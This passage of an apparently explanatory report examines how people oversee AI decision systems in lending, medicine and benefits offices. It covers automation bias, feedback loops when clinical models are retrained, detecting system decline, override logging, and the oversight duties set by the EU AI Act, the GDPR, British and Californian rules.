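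The machine correctly flags 180 of those patients and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. Each justified biopsy multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, because a worse machine would have flagged most of these patients too. Each needless biopsy divides those odds by three, because it is three times as likely with a worse machine. The 80 large reductions outweigh the 180 small increases, so the doctor loses faith in a machine that is better than she is. She never checks the 720 patients it correctly left unflagged, who are the best evidence in its favour.

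Eventually she goes back to her own judgment. She orders some biopsies that the machine would not have recommended, and she discovers when it would have been right. Her belief in the machine recovers until she follows it again, and then false alarms start to weaken that belief. The cycle repeats, so she never settles on always following the machine or always overruling it.

The opposite failure can occur when most patients need the procedure. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 do, and the hospital has the worse machine. While the doctor follows it, she sees 560 justified biopsies and only 60 needless ones, but doesn't learn that it missed 240 patients who needed one. Her belief in the machine grows, and she may settle on it for good. If a run of early mistakes sends her back to her own judgment first, she may correctly reject it, so the result depends partly on luck.

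With these accuracies, the formulas of de Véricourt and Gurkan imply that a doctor will never stop doubting a machine that is better than she is when fewer than about 33 per cent of patients need a biopsy. When more than about 65 per cent do, she may settle on a machine that is worse. Between those figures, she eventually learns which kind she has. A loan officer is probably closer to settling on a worse machine, because most approved loans are repaid and she never finds out which applicants she refused on the model's advice would have repaid.

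More suspicion does not reliably solve the problem. If the doctor gives the machine's mistakes too much weight, she is less likely to adopt a worse machine but may permanently reject a better one.

Learning from the unverified cases solves the problem. In the first example, the better machine flags 260 of 1,000 patients, whereas a worse one would flag 380. A doctor who considered how often the machine does not flag a patient, and how often she agrees, would learn which machine she had without any extra biopsies. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she would also learn this if she saw the outcome for every patient, or if she always acted on her own judgment and only compared the machine's answers afterwards. An organisation could use this last arrangement for a trial period before letting staff see a new system's recommendations.

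ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* concludes that people may keep overriding a good system even without an inherent mistrust of machines. Its proof shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often, and it assumes that the machine's accuracy stays the same. If the model changes every month, even a supervisor who sees every outcome may be learning about a version that the organisation has already replaced.

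### Clinical models retrained after doctors acted

When doctors act on a model's prediction and prevent the outcome, the hospital's records may no longer show how high the risk was without treatment. Suppose a model predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, and gives 100 patients a 40 per cent risk. Doctors treat them early and only 20 go into shock. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will learn that such patients have a 20 per cent risk. Doctors may then leave similar patients untreated, and 40 in every 100 of them will go into shock.

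Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call this a model becoming a "victim of its own success" and contrast it with a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their hypothetical example of the latter, a hospital withholds ECMO, a treatment that oxygenates blood outside the body, from anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10 per cent. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO from such patients and they die. After retraining, the model predicts that none of them will survive, even if better equipment could by then save some.

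Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using 130,000 critical-care admissions at two American health systems. Retraining a model could help at first, but it could also make the model worse once clinicians had acted on its predictions. The harm could spread to other models. If doctors use one model to prevent sepsis, they also prevent some deaths, which distorts the records that a later model learns from to predict death.

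The usual measure of accuracy may not reveal the problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could increase false positives while the model's AUROC appeared stable. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even if more healthy patients then cross the alarm threshold. In that study, retraining on the full history worked better than repeated updates on recent data alone.

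A fall in measured accuracy can be equally misleading. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated clinicians treating the patients that a published model flagged. As more treatments succeeded, the model's measured accuracy dropped sharply, though the model had not changed. A hospital that saw only the falling score might replace a system that was saving lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses the reverse case, in which a model stays accurate while its use harms patients.

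Most of this evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers choose how often clinicians act and how well the treatment works, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in real hospitals. But the conditions for the effect do exist in practice. Scotland's health service has a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that when researchers developed the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third and might act on it.

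*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains why simply replacing the old score with a new one is risky in that situation. The new score is trained on outcomes for patients whose doctors could see the old one. Once the new score replaces it, doctors lose the warnings that were keeping some of those patients out of hospital.

A model that is never updated can become less accurate. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, over the following six years. Without retraining, its predictions were correct for 83.0 per cent of emergency patients. Retraining every six months raised this to 85.9 per cent, and retraining every three months gave a similar 85.7 per cent. The original model got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022. No doctor acted on the predictions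 in this simulation, so the model did not affect the data used to retrain it. Retraining is safest where the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model.

### When corrections speed up learning

Robotics research gives the best case for learning from human intervention. A robot that learns by trial and error wastes much of its time on hopeless attempts, and a person who takes over when it gets stuck can show it what to try. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how people intervene, then designed a learning method based on what they found.

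In an initial study, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single bad move. Their corrections were worse than the demonstrations people gave when performing the task themselves. Sometimes a person and the robot had different workable plans, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right, and training the robot to copy the person would have given it conflicting examples.

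The researchers therefore treated each correction as a hint. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for trying what the person did, but measures long-term success only by whether the task gets done. Keeping the two calculations separate prevents the bonus from also rewarding the mistakes that led the person to step in. The bonus has less effect as people intervene less often.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, the method achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than other ways of learning from corrections, and needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. On a harder task, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a bag, the robot succeeded in half of its attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. The tests were small, with one person supervising the three arm tasks and four people taking part in the simulated comparison.

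Unlike the credit model, the robot can try the task again and test whether its own method works, so a poor correction wastes some time but is not learned permanently. A bank that refuses an applicant gets no second attempt, but it can also treat an override as a reason to investigate rather than as the right answer.

### Noticing that a system has got worse

The case for having a person oversee a changing system depends partly on that person noticing when it gets worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per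 cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to cognitive forcing. This group classified each recording and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The others saw the AI's answer first.

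Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent on the first ten recordings to 58 per cent on the last ten. The unaided answers of the people who answered first serve as a baseline, and these did not get significantly worse. From the second set onwards, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than this baseline, so the AI was leading people to abandon correct answers.

Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last set, people who had answered before seeing the AI's answer ended up with 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw it first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The people who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI when their answers differed.

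Only six people, or 12.5 per cent, reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though by the end the AI was wrong every time.

The same people also intervened too much at the start. The AI alone would have scored 90 per cent on the first set, nine percentage points more than the participants scored with its help. They must have overturned between 10 and 21 per cent of its correct answers, depending on how many caught its one mistake. In the last set, where every AI answer was wrong, they corrected 58 per cent. People may therefore overrule an accurate system too often and still accept too many wrong answers from an inaccurate one.

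The trial has important limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were medical students in their final year, and only 11 were experienced physicians, although experience made no detectable difference. Everyone met the four sets in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. The last set combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched pictures, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Few real systems fail so quickly or so completely, and a doctor in a clinic would also have a patient to examine. The AI was not learning, because the researchers had edited its answers in advance, so the result concerns people's ability to notice a decline, whatever its cause.

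Someone who knew the right answers would have seen the decline much more easily. A system that is right 60 per cent of the time gets seven or fewer answers right in 83 per cent of samples of ten, compared with only 7 per cent for a system that is right 90 per cent of the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people could adjust their reliance on an assistant to its accuracy over a few rounds if they learned the right answers. The paper adds that such feedback may be rare, late or hard to interpret outside an experiment.

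No individual reviewer can detect smaller declines in accuracy. Reliably detecting a fall from 90 to 87 per cent would require the right answers to more than 800 cases, so this monitoring should be done by whoever sees the results across all cases.

### Keeping the outcomes that retraining needs

The simplest protection is for the bank to record each override, with the model's version, its recommendation, the officer's decision and her reason. If the bank refused the loan, it should record the outcome as unknown rather than guess whether the applicant would have repaid.

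The loan officer's reason for an override determines how developers can use it. If she refused a loan because the model had read a yearly salary as a monthly one, developers can confirm the error from the payslip and use the correction to fix the fault. If she refused it because of a new lending policy, they should change the rules rather than let the model infer the policy from examples. If she refused it only because she thought the applicant looked risky, they should treat her judgment as a prediction to test, not as a training label.

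To test such predictions, the bank can exempt a random sample of cases from overrides. Suppose it lends to 40 randomly chosen applicants from the 200 the officer wanted to refuse. About 30 will repay and ten will default, which costs the bank roughly £14,000 at the earlier figures. The bank learns that around 75 per cent of such applicants repay, give or take 13 points. When developers retrain the model, they can count each of the 40 five times so that the sample represents all 200.

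Whether such a sample is ethical depends on what happens to the people in it. A default can hurt the borrower as well as the bank, so the bank might offer smaller loans and exclude anyone who plainly cannot afford one. A benefits office could pay a random sample of small claims that an officer had doubts about, but it should not randomly refuse emergency housing to learn how families cope without it.

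In medicine, the equivalent is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors do not see the model's score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that to update the score safely, developers need up-to-date data from ordinary practice without it. Patients in the hold-out set still receive normal care, but they lose whatever benefit the score brings. Withholding the score is easier to defend when nobody yet knows whether it helps than when a trial has shown that it prevents deaths.

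Where random samples are unacceptable, better follow-up can recover some of the missing information. A bank could check whether applicants it refused repaid loans from other lenders, though the terms may have differed. A hospital can record which patients had a high score and what treatment they then received. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that Vaid recommends systems to track everyone affected by a model's predictions.

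Balcarcel and colleagues describe models that use treatment records to predict how a patient would fare under each possible treatment. Such a model could estimate a 40 per cent risk of shock without early treatment and 20 per cent with it, instead of giving one figure that combines the two. But it needs data from trials, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest randomly assigning whole hospital units to work with or without a model. Such a trial gives the clearest evidence of whether the model helps patients, but it can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time it ends.

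### Reviewing the update instead of each case

If developers collect new data continuously but release changes only after a review, people can examine one update instead of thousands of separate decisions. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a bank that tests each new lending model on 100 existing client files. Relationship managers compare the model's recommendations with their own, and the model team investigates whether any differences reflect a real pattern or quirks in the data. The bank approves the model only when its recommendations agree well enough with the managers' and the team understands the remaining disagreements.

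This test can find gross errors with little effort, but it measures agreement with the managers rather than accuracy. If the model learned from the managers' past refusals, its decisions may match theirs because it has copied their mistakes. The test set should therefore include files with known outcomes, including some from the random sample of overridden cases. A hundred files also give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the model gets five wrong, its true error rate could be from about 2 to 11 per cent.

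The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. To have changes reviewed in advance, a manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its submission for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change.

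Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of a heart-sound classifier might be allowed to retrain it for a new microphone, provided the new version still detects 95 per cent of murmurs in a fixed set of test recordings. Changes outside the plan fall under the FDA's normal rules, which may require a new application.

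Balcarcel and colleagues object that traditional device regulation assumes a fixed product, and that approval before use is not enough for a model that keeps changing and also changes the practice around it. Change plans largely address changes to the model, but they address its effects on practice only if the test data are sound. A retrained sepsis model could pass every test in its plan and still underestimate risk if the test records came from patients whom the previous version's warnings had protected.

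Lanzolla and colleagues offer a more general scheme, in which the controls depend on whether a model adapts in use and how far its decisions reach. Rules-based controls check a system with clearly defined limits, for instance by testing it for bias before release. Ex-post alignment means judging the results after the system has acted, for instance through audits, because nobody can fully specify its logic in advance. Propagation-risk controls check for errors that spread between systems, such as a pricing mistake that passes through a chain of suppliers.

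| | Decisions affect one function | Decisions affect many functions or organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Rules-based controls | Rules-based and propagation-risk controls |
| Adaptive model | Rules-based controls and ex-post alignment | All three |

A global bank in their research has made such controls part of ordinary work. For each use of AI, a committee records the risk level, the checks it requires, and who may approve changes to the model and under what conditions. The bank built these requirements into its lending software, so staff cannot skip a check, and both the business side and the risk team must agree to any exception.

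The evidence for the scheme is limited. Between 2022 and 2025, Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed managers and practitioners at seven organisations, including Barclays, Lloyds, Danske Bank and Nasdaq, and drew on documents from more than 40 other financial institutions. They did not measure whether organisations with these controls made fewer bad decisions than those without. Banks have independent risk departments and long experience of validating models, which a housing office may lack. The scheme also uses disagreements between experts and the model to improve the model, which is safe only if somebody checks which side was right.

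A small office can still adopt the rule about who approves changes. If its benefits system retrains itself every night and puts the result straight into use, a few weeks of mistaken overrides can change who gets housing support without anyone deciding that it should. The office could let the system keep retraining every night, but leave the old version in use until a named person has compared it with the new one on cases with known answers.

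## What the law asks of human reviewers

In the European Union, the benefits office would have to consider the law as well as results when choosing its arrangement. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes by itself. Both laws rely on human reviewers. Adding a reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk under the AI Act, but it can take a decision outside the GDPR's main restriction. The GDPR therefore gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only.

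### The AI Act's duties

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples including CV-sorting software, credit scoring and some systems that control access to public services. A system that helps decide who gets housing support would probably belong to that last group. The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, in this case the company that developed the system and the benefits office.

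Article 14 deals with the provider. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the officer to:

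- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, overturning correct output. It gives the officer the power to override but sets no standard for how well she uses that power.

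A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm, EU or national law can waive this rule if it considers the double check disproportionate.

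The word "separately" matters, because in flight simulations crews of two made as many automation errors as people working alone. Separate checks reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20 per cent of false matches and rejects a third of genuine ones, roughly the rates in the test with difficult photographs. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 4 per cent of the false matches, but at least one will reject 56 per cent of the genuine ones. That trade-off may be good when a match leads to an arrest and bad when the police are looking for a missing child.

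The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The office must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

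Article 26 otherwise leaves the deployer free to organise its staff as it likes. It sets no maximum caseload, so an office could train its officers well and still give each of them 200 files a day. The requirement for "necessary support" might rule that out, but regulators and courts have yet to say.

The office can't avoid these duties by having an officer sign every decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, however much people take part in its decisions. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that this is because a reviewer does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it.

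Providers may be able to avoid these requirements, because the Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, and the provider judges whether its own system qualifies. One exemption covers systems that look for patterns in past human decisions and are not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a system may influence people even if its provider did not intend it to. The exemption sets no standard for the review, and no authority checks the provider's judgment before the system goes on sale.

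### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The lawmakers delayed the articles because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

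Systems already on the market before the relevant date do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. Whether an adaptive system has to comply may therefore depend on whether retraining counts as such a change. Under the Act as first adopted, systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

The omnibus also weakened a broader duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

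A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was available, on quality management. The one on human oversight was still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October.

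The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Other clauses cover overloaded reviewers and ways to keep the people who check biometric matches independent. If the testing clause stays in the final version, it could lead providers to test whether people accept wrong output, which they cannot learn by putting a warning in the manual.

Until then, organisations have to work with provisional guidance. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published an interim guide, *Human oversight guideline*. The Commission took comments on its draft guidelines until 23 June 2026. It had given no clear date for a final version, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

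### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing somebody housing support would have such an effect. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or where the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

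White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI omnibus became law.

Under the joint guidelines on Article 22 from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision can still be based "solely" on automated processing even if a person signs it. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so an officer who signs refusals without opening the files does not meet the test.

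In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, two companies could split a decision between them and leave the applicant without the protection of Article 22.

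On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the ruling, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide differently. They conclude that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their AI Act oversight duties and the reviewer knows about automation bias.

The Court did not say how strong the influence has to be. In the case before it, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. But frequent agreement is weak evidence of deference if the system is accurate. When a system is right 99 times in 100, an officer who checks every file perfectly will agree with it 99 times, only one fewer than an officer who checks nothing. A court would learn more from whether an officer opened the evidence, how long she took and what she did when an applicant supplied a new fact.

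The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, addresses the practical side of the same problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper does not interpret the law. It defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and as effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

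The EDPS definitions are more demanding than the legal test. The officer who corrects 40 wrong recommendations but overrides 45 right ones may have full authority, understand the system and read every page of the file. That would probably satisfy the guidelines on Article 22. Under the EDPS definitions, however, her oversight is neither meaningful nor effective if quality is measured by accuracy.

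The EDPS also proposes a presumption of automation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and design oversight accordingly. One example the EDPS gives is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. They may often have been right to, but under the presumption the force would have to plan for the possibility that nobody was judging the cases independently.

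### British and Californian rules

Britain has loosened the GDPR's default rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These rules do not apply if a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result.

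California's privacy regulations define the reviewer's role more exactly. A decision has human involvement if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules do not cover such decisions. When businesses use automated technology for other significant decisions, such as those on jobs or loans, they must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that already use the technology this way must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules do not apply to public agencies.

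The Californian test is the easiest of these to apply, because a business can use job descriptions, training records and logs to show whether its reviewers meet it. But like the European guidelines, it covers how people review decisions rather than whether they catch errors, so a lender could satisfy all three conditions with a reviewer who corrects one error in five.

### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

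As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They think the duty is awkwardly placed, because the provider must enable awareness of automation bias but the bias occurs in the deployer's office. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and what happens to an officer who makes a mistake, all of which may also affect how much she relies on the system.

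Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a court could still interpret its requirement for competent, trained and supported reviewers as including a duty to address the bias. This is plausible because Parliament and Council named the bias in another article and are unlikely to have meant deployers to ignore it, but no court has settled the question.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot assume a one-sentence warning in the manual is enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so the provider has to consider whether its warning works. The experiments partly support them. Training about automation bias made students less likely to follow wrong instructions but did not help them notice problems that the aid had missed.

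The law is also hard to enforce because automation bias is hard to prove. If the office wrongly refuses an applicant, a regulator may suspect that the officer deferred to the system, but the error could equally have come from tiredness, a misunderstanding of the rules or a misleading document. Showing a bias normally requires evidence from many decisions, and re-creating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Courts have no established test for automation bias in an individual.

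Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to depend on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of review. An expert could look at what the provider told officers about the bias and how quickly the officers decided. If an officer approved 40 refusals in 20 minutes, the time stamps show that she can't have read the files, whatever she was thinking. The Act's record-keeping rules are therefore more useful to a regulator than the duty of awareness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) likewise describes the difficulty of defining when an overseer has recognised automation bias or when oversight is effective.

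The duty may also lead providers to encourage excessive intervention. Because the Act mentions only over-reliance, a provider can protect itself by making users doubt the system, while other people bear the harm when those users overturn correct decisions. Suppose a prominent warning raises the officer's correction rate from 40 to 50 per cent and her false override rate from 5 to 8 per cent. If the system is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, she now corrects 50 of its errors but overturns 72 of its correct decisions. The warning reduces over-reliance, but the total number of wrong decisions rises by 17, from 105 to 122.

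Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen this emphasis because they prefer some human error to a shift of power from people to machines. That explanation would probably not satisfy an applicant who loses her home because an officer overturned a correct recommendation.

They propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including algorithm aversion. Testing every oversight arrangement for bias would be the most reliable approach, but they doubt that regulators would require such expensive testing for all high-risk systems. A checklist based on the research would be cheaper. It could establish whether an office had considered its officers' workload, but not whether those officers catch errors.

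### What an oversight duty takes for granted

A duty of human oversight assumes that the reviewer can spot the AI's errors, will act on them and will improve the result by doing so. It may also assume that the reviewer is the right person to be held responsible for the decision. Each assumption holds in only some workplaces.

An officer can spot a misread salary by checking the payslip, but discrimination usually shows up only across many cases. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment system whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system has missed its target, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

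A reviewer who reads one CV at a time cannot notice a difference in the rates at which men and women are selected. An auditor would need records of about 350 men and 350 women to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between selection rates of 30 and 40 per cent. Even if the auditor found a difference, the employer might consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio.

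*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports an EU-funded experiment on whether professionals reject discriminatory advice from an AI. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and they made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. They followed both kinds equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

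Participants who had the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. Some may not have noticed the discrimination, and others may not have thought it was their job to correct it. The experiment cannot show how they would behave if their employer faced a lawsuit, but it gives employers good reason to test and repair the system before relying on staff to filter out its bias.

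Reviewers also fail to act on errors they have noticed. Sometimes they fear blame, and sometimes, as the EDPS points out, they lack the power to override the system. In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm worked. Article 26 addresses this lack of power by requiring that reviewers have authority, but it does less for reviewers who have authority and expect to be blamed for using it.

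Whether human intervention improves results depends on the task. The EDPS lists the belief that people and machines work better together as a flawed assumption. Experiments on combined performance mostly support the EDPS's view, except where the person is better than the AI or has information it lacks. A legal duty that covers every high-risk use will therefore help in some uses and do harm in others, unless organisations can adapt the oversight to the task.

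Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it does not require somebody to approve every output. The draft standard has clauses on continuous monitoring, intervening when an alert appears, and reviewing decisions afterwards. For the yearly renewal of unchanged claims, an office might meet the Act's requirements by auditing a sample. It would still need an exception under the GDPR if the system could stop somebody's payments by itself.

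The officer is often the wrong person to answer for the whole decision, because she did not choose the system, set its threshold or decide how many files she would receive. It is fair to hold her responsible for opening the payslip if she had time. The AI Act sensibly places its oversight duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual reviewer. But it does not prevent an organisation from blaming its staff internally, and the EDPS warns against using a person in the process to deflect accountability.

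### The case against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green takes these weaknesses as a reason to stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and objected that people mostly cannot do the oversight required. He also argued that the policies give false assurance of protection, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and for agencies and vendors to shift the blame to front-line staff.

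The second objection is more serious. Oversight that achieves little wastes some salaries, but if a council relies on the promise of oversight to approve a system it would otherwise have rejected, the rule has made applicants worse off.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human review it proposes will work. The plan would then need democratic review and approval, as *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* also notes. The benefits office would have to publish the system's error rate and its officers' c and w from a trial on old applications before using the system on live claims. If the officers made the recommendations worse, the office could not present their signatures as a safeguard.

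This goes further than the AI Act. The Act makes providers assess a high-risk system before they sell it, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require a deployer to show that its own reviewers improve decisions. Small offices might struggle to run trials, though several could share one if they used the same system and had similar staff. A council committee might also approve a poor system because its members did not understand the figures.

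Green's scheme leaves a gap for people whose cases an approved system gets wrong, and better evidence would not close it. If a council approves a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the other 5 per cent of applicants still need somebody to hear them.

### Hearings, accountability and acceptance

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that accuracy was never the only purpose. Another purpose is contestability, the chance to challenge a decision before somebody who can change it. A reviewer who hears challenges is better placed to judge a decision than one who signs off on everything, because applicants choose which decisions to challenge and can supply facts the system didn't have.

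Suppose the system wrongly refuses 50 of the 1,000 applicants and rightly refuses 250. Forty of those wrongly refused appeal, as do 60 of those rightly refused. If the officer corrects 40 per cent of wrong decisions (c) and reverses 5 per cent of right ones (w), as she did before the warning, she corrects 16 refusals and wrongly reverses three. Her review of all 1,000 applications lowered the number of correct decisions by five, but reviewing only the appeals raises it by 13, even before she learns anything new from the appellants. However, ten people with good claims never appeal, and they may be the ones with the least time, confidence or English. An office that relies on appeals has to make them easy and check some unchallenged refusals too.

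Another purpose of human review is accountability. An applicant is owed reasons from someone who can be questioned about them, and an official who must defend a refusal in public has an incentive to find out how the system reached it. If she can neither obtain that information nor decline to sign the decision, the manager who bought the system should answer for it instead.

Oversight may also make people more willing to accept a decision. In experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen and colleagues found that people saw machine decisions as less fair than human ones, but that even minimal human review removed the difference. This supports oversight rules, because people who think a procedure is fair have more reason to accept an unwelcome result. It also suggests that an agency could gain that acceptance with a little human time and keep most of the speed of automation.

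If minimal review is enough to make a decision seem fair, an agency can win applicants' acceptance with review that catches no errors. A regulator can then learn very little from applicants' satisfaction about whether the review improves decisions. People who believe an officer considered their case may also be less likely to appeal, so token review could leave more wrong refusals unchallenged than openly automated decisions would. To earn acceptance honestly, an agency could tell applicants what the officer looked at and how often such reviews change the result.

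## Checking the arrangement once it is running

The benefits office needs a record of each case to tell applicants how often its reviews change the result, or to find out whether those changes are any good. The software can create most of this record automatically.

### What to record for each case

| Record | What the office can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The AI's output, confidence score and version | How accurate each version is |
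| The officer's own answer, if she gave one first | How accurate she is unaided, and how often the AI changes her mind |
| The final decision | How often she overrides |
| Her reason | Which kinds of override turn out well |
| Time spent and documents opened | Whether she could have checked the file |
| The later outcome | Whether the decision was right |

The outcome is the hardest to obtain. Appeals will not reveal most wrongful grants, so each month the office should give a panel a random sample of cases to decide independently, including both cases where staff accepted the AI's recommendation and cases where they overrode it.

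A very short review time shows that nobody read the file, but a file may be open for ten minutes while the officer does something else. If managers rank officers by minutes per file, officers will learn to leave files open.

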